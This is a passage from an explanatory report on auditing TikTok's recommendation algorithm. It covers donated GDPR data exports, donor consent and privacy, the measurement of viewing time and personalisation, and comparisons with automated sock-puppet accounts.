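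To exclude newly created accounts, the system rejected histories that covered less than three months. Wedel and Ohme report that TikTok's export now typically covers only three months, so the same rule could reject many genuine donors today.

The researchers paid donors with Amazon gift cards after these checks. They spent about $6,900 on 347 people, an average of almost $20 each, so nearly everyone received close to the maximum. They promised to delete all user data within 36 months of the project's end and not to share it with third parties.

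### The researchers' legal basis

The right of access lets Mara obtain her file, but the researchers need their own legal basis to use it. Boeschoten and colleagues point to consent, one of the grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR. Some universities can instead rely on the article's provision for public-interest tasks, and would then ask for consent for research ethics reasons. The GDPR applies to institutions in the EU wherever their donors live, so it also protected the African and American donors whose data went to Zannettou's European colleagues.

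Where consent is the legal basis, it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A general privacy policy can explain what a study is about, but Boeschoten and colleagues say in their paper on Port that the consent form should state the specific purposes for which researchers will use the data. They also stress that researchers who use privacy-protecting software must still consult their ethics board and data protection officer.

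### Sensitive facts in a viewing history

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data revealing a person's political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation. Researchers need an additional justification to process such data, such as the donor's explicit consent or a law that permits the research. A list of videos can suggest all of these things without stating them. In 2022 the CJEU ruled that the extra protection can cover data from which such facts can be inferred. The case concerned a Lithuanian law under which officials' published declarations could reveal their sexual orientation by naming their partners.

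Researchers should therefore treat a long viewing history as sensitive from the start. Inferences drawn from it may also be wrong. Mara might have received fifty videos about depression because she has it, because a friend does, or because she once paused on such a video and TikTok kept recommending more. A false conclusion could harm her as much as a true one if it reached an employer or insurer.

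One safeguard is to analyse the content on the donor's device and send only the result. Boeschoten and colleagues suggest this for Instagram photographs, using software that detects the emotion on a face and sends only the label. This would be difficult with TikTok, because the software would have to look up thousands of videos before labelling them. Sending only a monthly count of political videos, for example, would also omit the order in which they appeared, which an auditor needs to study how a feed changes. Most audits will have to collect links to individual videos and protect them by restricting access and publishing only results for groups.

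Removing names does not make the data anonymous. Northeastern University's *General questions*, written for participants in a study of web use, explains that a participant who searches for their own name puts it into the dataset. The researchers identify participants by number and promise never to release data on individuals. Social Media Donator identified each donation by a code calculated from the donor's email address with a standard formula called MD5. This kept addresses out of the dataset, but anyone who knew Mara's address and had access to the data could calculate the same code and find her history.

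### Whether donors understand what they are giving

The average donor in Zannettou's study would have needed more than seven hours to check their 26,500 video views at one second per entry. Wedel and Ohme conclude that the volume of data makes "true informed consent hardly achievable", even when donors can review everything before donating.

TikTok's format makes the review harder still, because Mara would have to open each link to see what the video was. Researchers can learn much more than the list of links showed her. Zhao and colleagues describe how CANDOR analyses the images, transcribes the speech and reads the on-screen text of videos in TikTok histories. They address this problem by telling donors beforehand what researchers may infer, with examples, and explaining the limits of those inferences. Port's makers suggest that researchers could add charts, which would let Mara see, without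 reading every row, that a quarter of her viewing concerned one illness.

The option to delete entries is the most direct safeguard. Wedel and Ohme cite interviews by Groot Kormelink and colleagues (2025) in which participants appreciated this option, but some overlooked it or didn't know what to look for. The same research suggests that people who feel uneasy about sharing a platform's data tend to refuse altogether instead of deleting particular entries.

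In Wedel and Ohme's study, mainly first-time donors deleted data. Wedel and Ohme had suggested beforehand that people might stop deleting data once they had donated without bad consequences and come to trust the researchers. Returning donors may also have been less worried to begin with, or less willing to spend time on a second review.

When donors did delete entries, the datasets became significantly less complete. This is a particular problem for audits because people are likely to remove embarrassing or political videos, which may be the audit's subject. Deletion can also distort the remaining entries. Suppose Mara started three videos at 21:14:05, 21:14:14 and 21:14:40. If she deletes the second, she appears to have watched the first for 35 seconds instead of nine. Tools could avoid this error by removing the video's link but keeping its start time.

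Social Media Donator avoided such gaps by making the viewing history compulsory and letting donors include or exclude only whole fields. This produces better data, but a donor who wants to hide one video must either share it or leave the study.

People's stated concerns are also a poor guide to what they will agree to. He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe about sharing sensitive data to test hiring algorithms for discrimination. When asked to rank what mattered, participants prioritized privacy protection and the type of information requested. But when they chose between hypothetical projects, the project's goal and the payment influenced them more. They were also more willing to join projects that requested more data, perhaps because they thought it would contribute more to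 fairness.

These were hypothetical choices about hiring, so the results may not carry over to TikTok histories. But they are a reason not to treat a 95% sharing rate as proof that donors had weighed the risks. He and colleagues also cite research in which people struggled with abstract definitions of privacy technology but understood concrete scenarios. An invitation that shows one row of data before and after filtering is probably more useful than a paragraph about encryption.

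### Payment as pressure

Consent is less free if a person badly needs the money. Zannettou and colleagues suspect that their payments were especially attractive to people in African countries, where $20 buys more than in the United States. They see the wider mix of donors as a benefit, and it may be one, but a payment that is a small thank-you to some people can put strong pressure on others to donate.

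Paying by the field adds to the pressure, because a donor who kept their searches private lost a dollar. Donors also learn exactly what they would be sharing only after they have requested the file, waited for days and downloaded it, so if they then refuse, they have done most of the work for nothing.

Ethics committees can limit the amounts, and researchers can explain each field, as Zannettou's team did, so that people know what they are being paid for. A fixed payment that did not depend on the optional fields would avoid paying people extra to give up privacy. Researchers could also pay people who reach the review stage but decline to donate, though this would cost more and might attract people who never intended to donate. Wedel and Ohme paid a smaller sum, €5 for a person's first donation and €3 for each additional one, but this still rewards people for sharing data from more platforms.

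### Donors under 18

Both studies accepted only adults or advertised only to them. That avoids the question of whether a child can consent, but leaves out many of the people whose feeds most concern regulators. This is partly why audits of what minors see often use sock puppets.

Boeschoten and colleagues, in planning a study of Dutch adolescents, say that researchers would need consent from both the teenagers and their parents. Parental consent protects a 14-year-old from agreeing to something they don't understand, but a parent who sits beside them while they review their data might learn from the viewing history about the teenager's sexuality, a health problem or a conflict at home. Researchers could ask parents to approve the study from a sample file and let the teenager inspect the real one alone. The teenager also needs to be able to refuse after a parent has agreed.

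### Withdrawing a donation

A donor who has consented under the GDPR can withdraw that consent, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The researchers must then stop relying on that consent to use the data. The analysis they have already done remains lawful, and they can't practically remove one donor's data from a published average.

Withdrawal conflicts with anonymity, because researchers can delete Mara's data only if they can find it. Under TU Darmstadt's *Privacy Policy* for one donation study, the donor's device stores an identifier for each upload, and the researchers can delete the data only if the donor emails them those identifiers. The researchers don't need a list of names, but a donor who replaces their phone may lose the identifiers needed to withdraw. With Social Media Donator's email code, Mara would need to remember only her email address, but others could use that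 address to identify her.

### Other people's data

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a donor's consent does not resolve privacy concerns about third parties. The simplest safeguard is to leave out data the audit doesn't need, and an audit of recommended videos rarely needs private messages. Social Media Donator removed them automatically, so donors could not share them even if they wanted to.

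It was less strict about other fields. Donors could sell the researchers a list of their followers, and the dataset contains 43,642 follower records. The page warned that such a list might identify the donor, but the followers had not consented. The published analysis relied mainly on viewing histories, likes and the accounts that donors followed, so the team probably didn't need the follower lists. Collecting the text of comments is also hard to justify for an audit of TikTok, because the export doesn't show which video a comment was about.

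Some studies do need conversations, and their tools partly protect the people in them. In one study of WhatsApp group chats, Port lists the members' names on the donor's device and asks the donor to pick their own. It can then discard everyone else's messages, or replace the other names with labels and count only how often people reply to one another. Garimella's WhatsApp tool collects messages from groups the donor selects, replaces names and phone numbers with codes, and blurs faces before storing the images. It keeps much more of the conversation, so the privacy risk is greater. Zhao and colleagues warn that automatic filters can miss nicknames and local references, which may be enough for someone in the same town to recognise a person who never joined the study.

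## Measuring personalisation in a donated viewing history

Mara's donated history consists mainly of links and start times, to which the researchers have added each video's length, author and hashtags. They use these few fields to try to work out how she responded to each video, and whether TikTok chose it because of something she had done earlier. They can work out her response mostly by arithmetic, but TikTok's reasons are much harder to infer because researchers have to assume what a personalised feed would look like.

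### From start times to viewing time

Zannettou and colleagues used the gap between the start of one video and the start of the next as the viewing time, which works as long as the donor goes straight on to another video. If the donor puts the phone down for half an hour, the gap will be at least half an hour, however short the video was.

To separate viewing from breaks, the team used a method that Halfaker and colleagues had published in 2015 for dividing records of online activity into sessions. It treats the gaps as a mixture of two bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, one for viewing and one for breaks. The probability density of a gap *g* is then:

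*p*(*g*) = *πN*₁(*g*) + (1 − *π*)*N*₂(*g*)

Here *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the two bell curves, and *π* is the proportion of gaps that belong to the first. Software fits the curves to the data and assigns each gap to one of them. In this dataset the dividing line was 105 seconds, and 98.5% of the gaps were that long or shorter. The team treated longer gaps as breaks and did not estimate a viewing time for the videos before them.

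The researchers then calculated a measure they call attention, which is the viewing time divided by the video's length, as a percentage. A score of 100% or more means that the donor reached the end, and 200% means that they watched the video twice. When counting finished videos, the team capped the score at 100%. With invented values, part of Mara's record might look like this:

| Start time | Video length | Gap before next video | Attention |
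|---|---|---|---|
| 21:14:05 | 30 seconds | 9 seconds | 30% |
| 21:14:14 | 20 seconds | 26 seconds | 130%, capped at 100% |
| 21:14:40 | 60 seconds | 45 seconds | 75% |
| 21:15:25 | 15 seconds | 25 minutes 37 seconds | Unknown |

Mara watched for at least 80 seconds and finished one of the three videos the method can measure. She may have watched the fourth in full before her break, so totals calculated this way are minimums.

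The gap shows only when the next video began, so Mara could have spent some of those 26 seconds reading comments or talking to someone in the room. The cut-off also means that no video longer than 105 seconds can count as finished. If she watches a three-minute video to the end, the 180-second gap is wrongly classed as a break, and if she leaves after one minute, the video counts as unfinished.

This probably made little difference to the study, because about three quarters of the videos lasted 35 seconds or less. But TikTok raised its maximum video length from three minutes to ten in February 2022, around when the donated records end. A team studying newer histories would do better with a cut-off that depends on each video's length.

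### What the donors watched, finished and liked

The median donor spent 27 minutes a day on TikTok and watched about 90 videos. Donors watched 45% of videos to the end and left 24% less than a fifth of the way through. Their completion rates varied less than might be expected, with 70% of donors finishing between 30% and 50% of their videos and nobody finishing more than 65%.

Only 10.3% of the 9.2 million views were of videos from accounts the donor already followed. Donors followed an average of 40 accounts on the first day of their records and about 350 after 120 days, yet these accounts' share of their viewing stayed at around 10%. Zannettou and colleagues suggest that TikTok limits how many videos it shows from followed accounts. That is plausible, since following more accounts should give TikTok far more of their videos to choose from. However, the app has a separate "Following" feed,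 and the export does not show which feed a video came from, so some of the 10.3% may be videos that donors sought out themselves.

Whether donors preferred videos from accounts they followed depends on the measure. They finished 38% to 42% of those videos, compared with 44% to 46% of the others, but they liked a larger share of them. Over 120 days, that share rose from 12% to 18% for followed accounts and from 6% to 12% for the others. (The paper's summary says the rate doubled for followed accounts, but its detailed figures show that it doubled for the others.) People may like a friend's video out of loyalty and still swipe away before it ends.

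To study change over time, the team aligned the histories by active days, so day 80 is the eightieth day on which a donor used the app. Average daily viewing rose from 107 videos on the first day to more than 200 after 80 days, and average daily viewing time rose from 29 minutes to more than 50 after 120 days. Over the same period, the proportion of videos that donors finished stayed about the same, whether the team set the threshold for finishing at 50% of a video's length or as high as 90%.

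The researchers had expected the proportion of videos people finished to rise as TikTok learned what they enjoyed. They suggest that it may be hard to predict which short videos someone will finish, or that TikTok may deliberately include videos people will skip, because unpredictable rewards can keep them scrolling. The data do not favour either explanation. The researchers also acknowledge that people with limited time may become choosier, in which case the completion rate could stay flat even if recommendations improved.

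### Whether people really watched more

Average viewing can rise without anyone watching more if light users drop out of the calculation. Suppose one donor watches 50 videos a day and has a 60-day record, while another watches 150 a day and has a 120-day record. Their average is 100 until day 60 and 150 afterwards, when only the second donor is counted.

In the TikTok study, only 26% of donors had 120 active days. Zannettou and colleagues repeated the analysis with just those donors and still found the increase, so a changing mix of people does not explain it. But they had recruited only current users with at least three months of history, so the result does not cover people who tried TikTok, lost interest and left.

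Counting only active days also hides how often people opened the app. Someone who used TikTok on half as many days, but for twice as long each day, would appear to have doubled their use. The first day of a record may not be the donor's first day on TikTok, because the export may omit older activity. Donors already followed 40 accounts on average, which suggests that many were not new.

The *Washington Post* later collected histories from its readers and also found that people's use had increased, according to Online Journalism Awards' *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'*. This makes it less likely that the first result was peculiar to its 347 donors, although people who have left TikTok are unlikely to send a newspaper their viewing history.

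### Sorting recommendations into "exploit" and "explore"

Viewing times show how people react to a feed, but not why TikTok chose each video. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi et al., 2024) tries to infer the reasons from the same donations. It divides recommendations into "exploit" videos, which the system selects because of the user's past behaviour or inferred interests, and "explore" videos, which it uses to test whether the user might like something else.

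Only TikTok knows why it recommended each video, so the researchers looked for similarities between each video and earlier ones in the donor's feed. They used the first 1,000 videos from each of the 220 donors who had at least that many. First they removed hashtags such as #fyp and #viral, which creators add to almost any video. They then grouped related hashtags, such as #bieber and #belieber, using Word2Vec, a language model that learns which words appear in similar contexts.

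A video counts as exploit if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- Its creator also made one of the previous 50 videos.
- It shares a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos that the donor liked.
- It shares a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos that the donor watched to the end.
- It shares a hashtag with any earlier video that the donor saved as a favourite.
- It shares a hashtag with any earlier video from an account the donor follows.

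All other videos count as explore. The paper also explains the last condition differently, as the donor following the video's own creator. It lists two more conditions, for videos by the same creator as a recent video that the donor liked or finished, but the first condition already covers those videos, so the extra conditions cannot change any label.

Vombatkere and colleagues chose the conditions from a longer list. They compared how often each candidate labelled videos as exploit in real feeds and in shuffled ones, and kept the set that best separated the two.

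### Labelling a short timeline by hand

Suppose Mara receives the eight videos below, and the method looks back at the previous four videos instead of 50. She follows none of the creators and saves no favourites.

| Video | Creator | Hashtag | Mara's response | Label and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | #roses | Skipped | Explore: nothing came before it |
| 2 | Ben | #baking | Finished | Explore: no match |
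| 3 | Dana | #baking | Skipped | Exploit: shares a hashtag with video 2, which she finished |
| 4 | Eli | #roses | Skipped | Explore: matches only video 1, which she skipped |
| 5 | Ben | #election | Skipped | Exploit: same creator as video 2 |
| 6 | Fay | #chess | Liked | Explore: no match |
| 7 | Gus | #baking | Skipped | Explore: video 2 is now too far back |
| 8 | Hana | #chess | Skipped | Exploit: shares a hashtag with video 6, which she liked |

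The exploit fraction is *N*/*W*, where *W* is the number of preceding videos in the window and *N* is how many of them are exploit videos. When Mara reaches the ninth video, the window contains videos 5 to 8, two of which are exploit videos, so the fraction is 2/4, or 50%. The researchers calculated this fraction at every position with *W* = 50 and averaged it across donors.

With the full window of 50, the method would label video 7 as exploit, because the window would include video 2. TikTok's reason for recommending video 7 would be the same with either window.

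The researchers also wanted to know whether a video suited one donor in particular. They inserted each video at the same position in every other donor's feed and counted the feeds in which it would receive the same label. With *k* such feeds and *m* donors, the personalisation score is 1 − *k*/*m*. If video 8 would also count as exploit in 22 of 220 feeds, its score would be 1 − 22/220, or 0.9, which suggests that it suits Mara much better than it suits most donors.

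### Results for 220 donors

On average, at least 50% of the donors' videos counted as exploit at most positions in the feed. The fraction rose at first, partly because there were few earlier videos to match, and was fairly stable after the first 100 videos.

Some matches occur by chance, so Vombatkere and colleagues made shuffled feeds by randomly swapping the videos at each position between donors. About 20% of the videos in these feeds counted as exploit. The team also ran five automated accounts that skipped, finished, liked and followed according to fixed probabilities. On average, 31% of the videos in these accounts' feeds counted as exploit.

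The researchers concluded that TikTok exploits users' interests in 30% to 50% of its recommendations. The upper figure is roughly the donors' exploit fraction, and the lower figure is that fraction minus the 20% found in shuffled feeds.

Simple subtraction removes too much, though, because chance matches inflate the estimate only among videos that TikTok did not personalise. Let *p* be the true share of personalised videos, and suppose the method recognises all of them and wrongly labels 20% of the rest as personalised. If it labels half of all videos as personalised, then *p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.5, so *p* = 37.5%.

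That is inside the published range, but the method surely misses some personalised videos. If it recognises only 60% of them, the equation becomes 0.6*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.5, and *p* rises to 75%, so 50% is not a true upper limit. According to the paper, the method may in some cases give only a lower bound.

The shuffled feeds are also an imperfect baseline. The researchers exchanged videos by position without matching dates, so a shuffled feed can place a December video from the United States beside a June video from Nigeria. Neighbouring videos in a real feed come from the same few days and usually suit the user's country and language. They will share more hashtags, such as those for Christmas or a football tournament, even if TikTok ignores what the person has liked or watched. Some of the difference between 20% and 50% could therefore reflect time and place rather than personalisation.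 Exchanging videos only between donors in the same country and week would give a fairer comparison, though 220 donors may be too few to do this.

The bots avoid some of this problem, but they have fewer opportunities to meet the method's conditions. One bot skipped every video and never liked or followed anything, so only the condition about repeated creators could apply to it. The lower figure for bots is therefore partly due to how the researchers programmed them.

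The average personalisation score was 0.83 for exploit videos and 0.08 for explore videos, but much of this gap follows from the definitions. A video with no hashtags from an unfamiliar creator would count as explore in nearly everyone's feed and score close to 0, even if TikTok had chosen it specifically for Mara.

Hashtags are a rough guide to a video's subject. Two videos about depression may share no hashtags, while a comedian and a therapist may both use #anxiety. Grouping similar hashtags helps with different spellings, but not when creators leave out a relevant hashtag or add an unrelated one to attract viewers. Researchers could reduce these errors by classifying the speech and images in the videos.

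### Do likes and follows drive personalisation?

Vombatkere and colleagues also compared two groups of 40 donors, one with high exploit fractions (averaging 74%) and one with low ones (averaging 31%). A low *p*-value in the table means that a difference as large as the one observed would be unlikely if the groups did not really differ.

| Behaviour | Low-exploit donors | High-exploit donors | *p*-value |
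|---|---|---|---|
| Average percentage of each video watched | 84% | 93% | 0.03 |
| Videos skipped within a second | 9% | 11% | 0.14 |
| Videos liked | 3% | 14% | 10⁻⁵ |
| Videos from followed accounts | 2% | 30% | 10⁻¹⁴ |

The team concluded that liking and following are the main drivers of personalisation on TikTok. But likes and follows are part of the definition of an exploit video, so the method would show a connection even if TikTok did not use them to recommend videos.

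A donor who likes 3% of videos has on average 1.5 liked videos in a window of 50, while one who likes 14% has seven. Each new video shown to the second donor could therefore share a hashtag by chance with almost five times as many liked videos. The paper notes that the groups were expected to differ on these behaviours because the behaviours influence the exploit fraction, but it still treats the differences as evidence that the behaviours are important.

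A better test would leave likes out of the definition and check whether donors who like more videos still receive more exploit recommendations. Even then, donors might like more videos because TikTok's recommendations already match their tastes. Vombatkere and colleagues point out that an earlier audit with automated accounts also found that follows had the strongest effect and likes the second strongest. That audit supports the conclusion more than the comparison of donors does, because its researchers controlled what the accounts did.

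### Political videos before Germany's 2025 election

Recent audits have more often measured how much content of a certain category people receive. This requires fewer assumptions than labelling each recommendation as personalised or not, though researchers still have to decide which videos belong to the category.

Researchers from the Weizenbaum Institute and the University of Zurich worked with the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk and newspapers in Stuttgart to collect TikTok histories before and after the German federal election of February 2025. *TikTok Users’ Encounters with Political Content during the 2025 German Federal Election* (Bruns, 2025) summarises a conference talk about the project. The team received 981 donations, but only 688 included a viewing history, apparently because TikTok changed the structure of its export during the study. The histories covered about 2.8 million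 videos.

The first published analysis, by Stuttgarter Zeitung and its partners, covered 681 donors. For each donor, the team calculated the percentage of videos watched since 1 January that were political, and averaged those percentages. This stops heavy users from dominating the result. If one donor watched 1,000 videos and another watched 100, and each saw ten political ones, the average of their percentages would be 5.5%, although political videos would make up only 1.8% of their combined viewing.

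In the average feed, 3.7% of videos had a political hashtag. Parties and politicians posted 1.2% of the videos, and a selection of political influencers posted at least 1.3%. In *Political content and news exposure of German TikTok users*, Wedel, Pfiffner and colleagues (2026) later analysed 624 of the histories using a broader definition of political content that included videos referring to a party. By this definition, about 5% of videos in the two months before the election were political, and the share rose as election day approached. Established news organisations accounted for about 1% throughout.

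These percentages depend on what researchers count as political. In *What's Political on TikTok?*, Greenfield, Wang and colleagues instead asked 366 people to mark the videos in their own feeds that they considered political and briefly explain why. This method can identify political videos without a political hashtag, but it is impractical for histories with thousands of entries.

Wedel and colleagues found no clear evidence that TikTok favoured extreme political content. Most of the political videos donors received matched their stated preferences, and populist or right-wing videos did not appear disproportionately often. A related analysis, *Supply and Demand of Political Content on TikTok in Germany* (Bruns, 2025), compared what donors saw with what political accounts posted. It found that accounts affiliated with the far-right AfD produced considerably more political content than those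 of other parties, but donors' feeds largely reflected their own leanings.

This is useful evidence that TikTok doesn't push AfD videos at everyone, but much weaker evidence about what it shows right-wing or undecided users. Around 80% of the 681 donors supported the Greens or the Left Party, leaving only about 140 for all the other parties. An algorithm that promoted extreme videos mainly to people who had already shown some interest in them could look harmless in this sample.

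Bruns reports that the AfD was also much more prominent in videos that mentioned parties than in videos from official party accounts. Counting these mentions could mislead, because many left-leaning users may have been watching criticism of the AfD. To study whether TikTok promotes a party, researchers need to know whether a video supports the party as well as whether it mentions it.

The amount of political content rose sharply after the centre-right CDU accepted AfD votes in parliament, and the increase was especially large for videos from left-wing parties. TikTok may have recommended political videos more readily after the vote, but people also had more reason to post and watch them. A viewing history can show precisely when the change happened, but not which of these caused it.

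The same problem affects comparisons between groups. German men received twice as many political videos as women on average, but they also followed more party accounts. NYU Tandon's *What's in your TikTok feed?* reported that men in the United States were 12.5% more likely than women to see videos about Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Damon McCoy, whose research project supplied the data, said it was still a big question how much of this came from the algorithm and how much from what people wanted.

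A French project begun in 2026 is combining public data with donated viewing histories. TikTok for Science's *Did TikTok fuel the violence of autumn 2026 in France?* (2026) analysed 964,000 public videos about that autumn's protests. The videos had 16 billion views in total, 14% of them on videos showing violence. Like the view counts for Berlin's parties, these totals do not show who watched, so the project is also asking users to donate their histories.

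### Mental health videos and "stickiness"

The *Washington Post* used donated histories to study how feeds respond to particular topics. Nearly 900 American TikTok users sent it records covering 14.8 million videos, and it published its analysis in December 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’?* (2025) reprints the findings and briefly describes the method.

The *Post* sorted the videos into topics by searching their transcripts and on-screen text for keywords, which avoids relying on creators' hashtags. For each mental health video in a user's history, it then compared the number of mental health videos among the previous 50 videos with the number among the next 50. It averaged the change separately for videos that users skipped and videos they watched at least 90% of.

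The newspaper reported that users had to skip an average of 2.2 mental health videos to undo the effect of watching one in full. For videos about cats or politics, the figure was 1.3. For example, if watching a mental health video were followed by an average increase of 0.22 videos on the topic, and skipping one by an average decrease of 0.10, it would take 2.2 skips to cancel one full view.

An increase of 2.2 videos and a decrease of 1.0 would give the same ratio, so readers cannot tell from the published figure how many extra videos people received. The number can be substantial for some users. About one in eleven videos in the feed of one donor, Amy Russell, concerned mental health. She said that scrolling past videos about ADHD did not seem to get rid of them.

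A before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of a single view. If Mara becomes worried about anxiety one evening, she may watch several videos about it, search for more and follow a therapist. The next 50 videos will reflect everything she did, but the *Post*'s method will attribute the change to each video she finished. This could make mental health videos seem stickier than cat videos if people tend to explore mental health in intense bursts.

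Edelson, who worked with the *Post* on related research, suggested that a topic may become sticky because users want it only some of the time. A skip could then mean either "not now" or "never again". A TikTok spokesperson called the *Post*'s method incomplete and said it did not reflect how the recommendation system worked.

Other research makes the users' complaints more credible, even if the exact ratio is uncertain. Kaplan and colleagues ran experiments with accounts they controlled and found that people may struggle to get TikTok to stop showing content they no longer want. The "Not Interested" option was the most effective explicit signal, but it is hard to find in the app.

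An earlier donation study of eating disorders compared groups of users rather than what happened before and after a view. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come* describes how Griffiths and colleagues collected a month of data that participants had downloaded themselves. They analysed more than a million videos and found that TikTok disproportionately recommended certain content to people with eating disorders, including videos about appearance, dieting and exercise, and toxic videos promoting eating disorders. *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, a review of this research, reports that the pattern did not depend on which videos participants had liked.

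This rules out likes as the only explanation, but it does not rule out viewing time. Someone with an eating disorder may linger on a video about dieting because it distresses them, and TikTok may treat the extra seconds as interest. The result harms a vulnerable user whatever the cause, so the comparison is a useful measure of exposure, even though it cannot show how much TikTok added to what the person's own viewing had prompted.

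## Donated traces compared with automated accounts

Researchers cannot rerun a donor's history with a single like removed to see how the recommendations would change. They can approximate this experiment with automated accounts, known as sock puppets, because they control what each account watches and clicks. But they have to choose that behavior themselves, and real users may behave differently.

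### How a sock-puppet audit works

Suppose researchers want to know whether liking cooking videos makes TikTok recommend more of them. They open two new accounts with the same language, location and declared age, and run them at the same time. Both accounts scroll through 250 videos and watch each one to the end, but one also likes every cooking video it receives. After several sessions, the researchers compare the feeds. If the account that liked cooking videos received many more of them, the likes probably caused the difference.

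Comparing one pair of automated accounts isn't enough, because even accounts that behave identically receive different videos. Researchers therefore also run pairs with no planned difference, to measure this noise. A gap between 30% cooking videos in one feed and 22% in the other means little if identical accounts often differ by ten percentage points.

Researchers also have to keep one test from influencing the next. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, ran each puppet in an isolated browser and used it only once. It also ran the puppets on computers in Kyrgyzstan so that their connections to YouTube were local.

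Kaplan and colleagues gave several TikTok accounts the same history. They recorded the messages the app sent to TikTok while one account watched videos, changed them so that they appeared to come from a new account, and sent them again. In a test with cooking videos, four copies received about as many cooking videos as the original account, and far more than accounts with no history. The team could then make one copy skip a topic and another mark it "Not Interested", with both starting from the same history.

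### What researchers gain from control

Researchers control what automated accounts do, so they can use them to test causes. If two accounts differ only in their likes, users' tastes can't explain a consistent difference between their feeds. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of Twitter, notes that automated accounts can also reveal an algorithm's starting point before a user's own activity obscures it. Another team can rerun the same script later to see whether the platform has changed.

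Automated accounts don't risk adding the messages of donors' friends to a dataset, and researchers can expose them to content that they shouldn't show to people. For example, no ethics committee would let a team ask a 14-year-old to watch videos about self-harm for a week. *The DSA's Blind Spot* studied advertising to minors without exposing any children to it. According to the summary in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), the study found that TikTok matched commercial videos to minors' interests five to eight times more strongly than it matched formal advertisements to adults' interests.

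Puppets can also be cheap to run. *TRACE* (Timmers, Vande Kerckhove and Dessain, 2026) reports a cost of about 11 cents per YouTube account, mostly for proxy servers, which make an account appear to connect from an ordinary home. Zannettou's team paid its donors almost $20 each. The 11 cents excludes the researchers' labour, which can be the main expense.

### What real histories add

Kaplan's automated accounts went through three phases of 200 videos each, or 600 in total. The median donor in Zannettou's study would have seen that many in under a week, and the average donor had watched about 26,500. Platforms may also treat new accounts differently from established ones. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that X may weight profile details differently for new users.

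Real users have mixed interests, whereas an automated account often has one assigned topic. A person might watch gardening, football, election news and videos of a cousin's band. Kaplan and colleagues point out that a person who rejects one topic may discover another they like, and so improve their feed in a way the automated accounts in the study could not.

Donated exports cover phone use, which is harder to study with puppets. Kaplan and colleagues cite an estimate that about two thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices, yet most puppet audits use the website. To study the app, they had to run simulated Android phones, get past the app's encryption protections and work out how it reported viewing to TikTok.

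Only data from real users can show how common an outcome is. The share of automated accounts that reach extremist videos depends on how researchers scripted them. If 20 of 100 donors have received such videos, 20% is the actual rate among those donors, although they may not be typical of the platform's users.

### Repeating an audit three years later

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tested how repeatable puppet audits are by trying to replicate Boeker and Urman's 2022 audit and the bot experiments of Vombatkere and colleagues. The work took about nine person-months over five months.

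One earlier team had published incomplete code, and the other team's link no longer led to any code. Boeker and Urman's bots had looked for videos about a sports event that was long over. TikTok had also changed. About one video in four was now an advertisement and one in twenty was a livestream, and the structure of the web page changed several times during the project.

The new audit ran in January and February 2025 with 17 scenarios. Each scenario used a control account and a "personalised" account. The two differed in location, viewing time, likes or follows, except in one scenario that measured noise. The accounts went through four sessions of 250 videos, about a day apart. In some scenarios the personalised account picked videos at random, and in others it looked for hashtags on broad subjects such as food, pets and comedy.

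The feeds of identical accounts had become much less alike. Boeker and Urman had found an average hashtag similarity of 35%, but Mosnar and colleagues found 10%, which made any effect harder to distinguish from chance.

The team concluded that watching was now the strongest signal, with following an account second. In the earlier audits, following had been the strongest. Boeker and Urman had found that watching was about as influential as liking, and that watching more than 75% of a video made little further difference. In the new audit, watching a video four times had a much stronger effect than watching it once. If this is right, people can steer their feeds towards a subject just by watching videos about it.

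The evidence for this ranking is thin, partly because most scenarios had only one pair of accounts. The team expected the similarity between paired feeds to fall from the first 125 videos to the last 125, as one feed became personalised. It fell by 2.1% when the personalised account watched random videos for longer and by 1.4% when it chose them by hashtag, but rose by 9.1% when it liked random videos.

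By a second measure, however, likes and follows had the clearer effect. The team expected a personalised feed to move towards less popular videos. For accounts that liked videos or followed creators at random, the average popularity of the videos in their feeds fell by 67%, compared with 18% for the controls. For accounts that watched random videos for longer, it fell by only 2%, compared with 38% for the controls. Mosnar and colleagues warn that a different metric can produce completely different findings.

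They also found that about 36% of videos matched the interests they had assigned by hashtag, and compared this with the 30% to 50% that Vombatkere and colleagues had reported. But the hashtags included #love, #fun and #food, which would appear often in almost anyone's feed.

The accounts also behaved unusually. In most scenarios, the control account watched every video to the end or for two minutes, whichever came first. None of the 347 donors in Zannettou's study finished more than 65% of their videos.

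### Using exports to check the puppets

After the experiment, Mosnar and colleagues requested the bots' data from TikTok under the GDPR. The watch histories matched the bots' activity almost exactly, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. The team found the same gap for ordinary accounts used only through the website, while actions taken in the phone app appeared as expected. TikTok may therefore never have registered many of the bots' likes and follows, which could explain why watching seemed to affect recommendations most.

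If TikTok did not register an account's likes, the recommender received the same behavioral data from that account and its control. The 9.1% rise in similarity after random liking would then be noise. The change attributed to watching random videos is less than a quarter of that size, so it could be noise too. The replication therefore can't establish that TikTok has changed how it weighs these signals.

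Researchers can check the automated accounts in later audits by requesting the accounts' data as a donor would, since they are the accounts' users. After a short pilot, they should compare the export with the script's record of what each account did, and fix any action missing from the export before starting the full audit. Karnam and colleagues made the same comparison, but used bots to test the exports. A like in the export proves only that the platform stored it, and the recommender may still have ignored it.

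Exports also can't show whether a platform has flagged an account as suspicious and changed its recommendations. TikTok banned five of Mosnar's bots towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards, about half of the roughly 40 accounts that the list of scenarios suggests the study used. In Italy, TikTok banned bots too quickly for the team to run the audit, possibly because some proxy servers were not in the country their provider had stated.

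Automated accounts usually break a platform's terms of service. Mosnar and colleagues argue that Article 40(12) of the DSA permits this for research on systemic risks, but that would not stop a platform's detection software from closing the accounts.

### The amplification paradox

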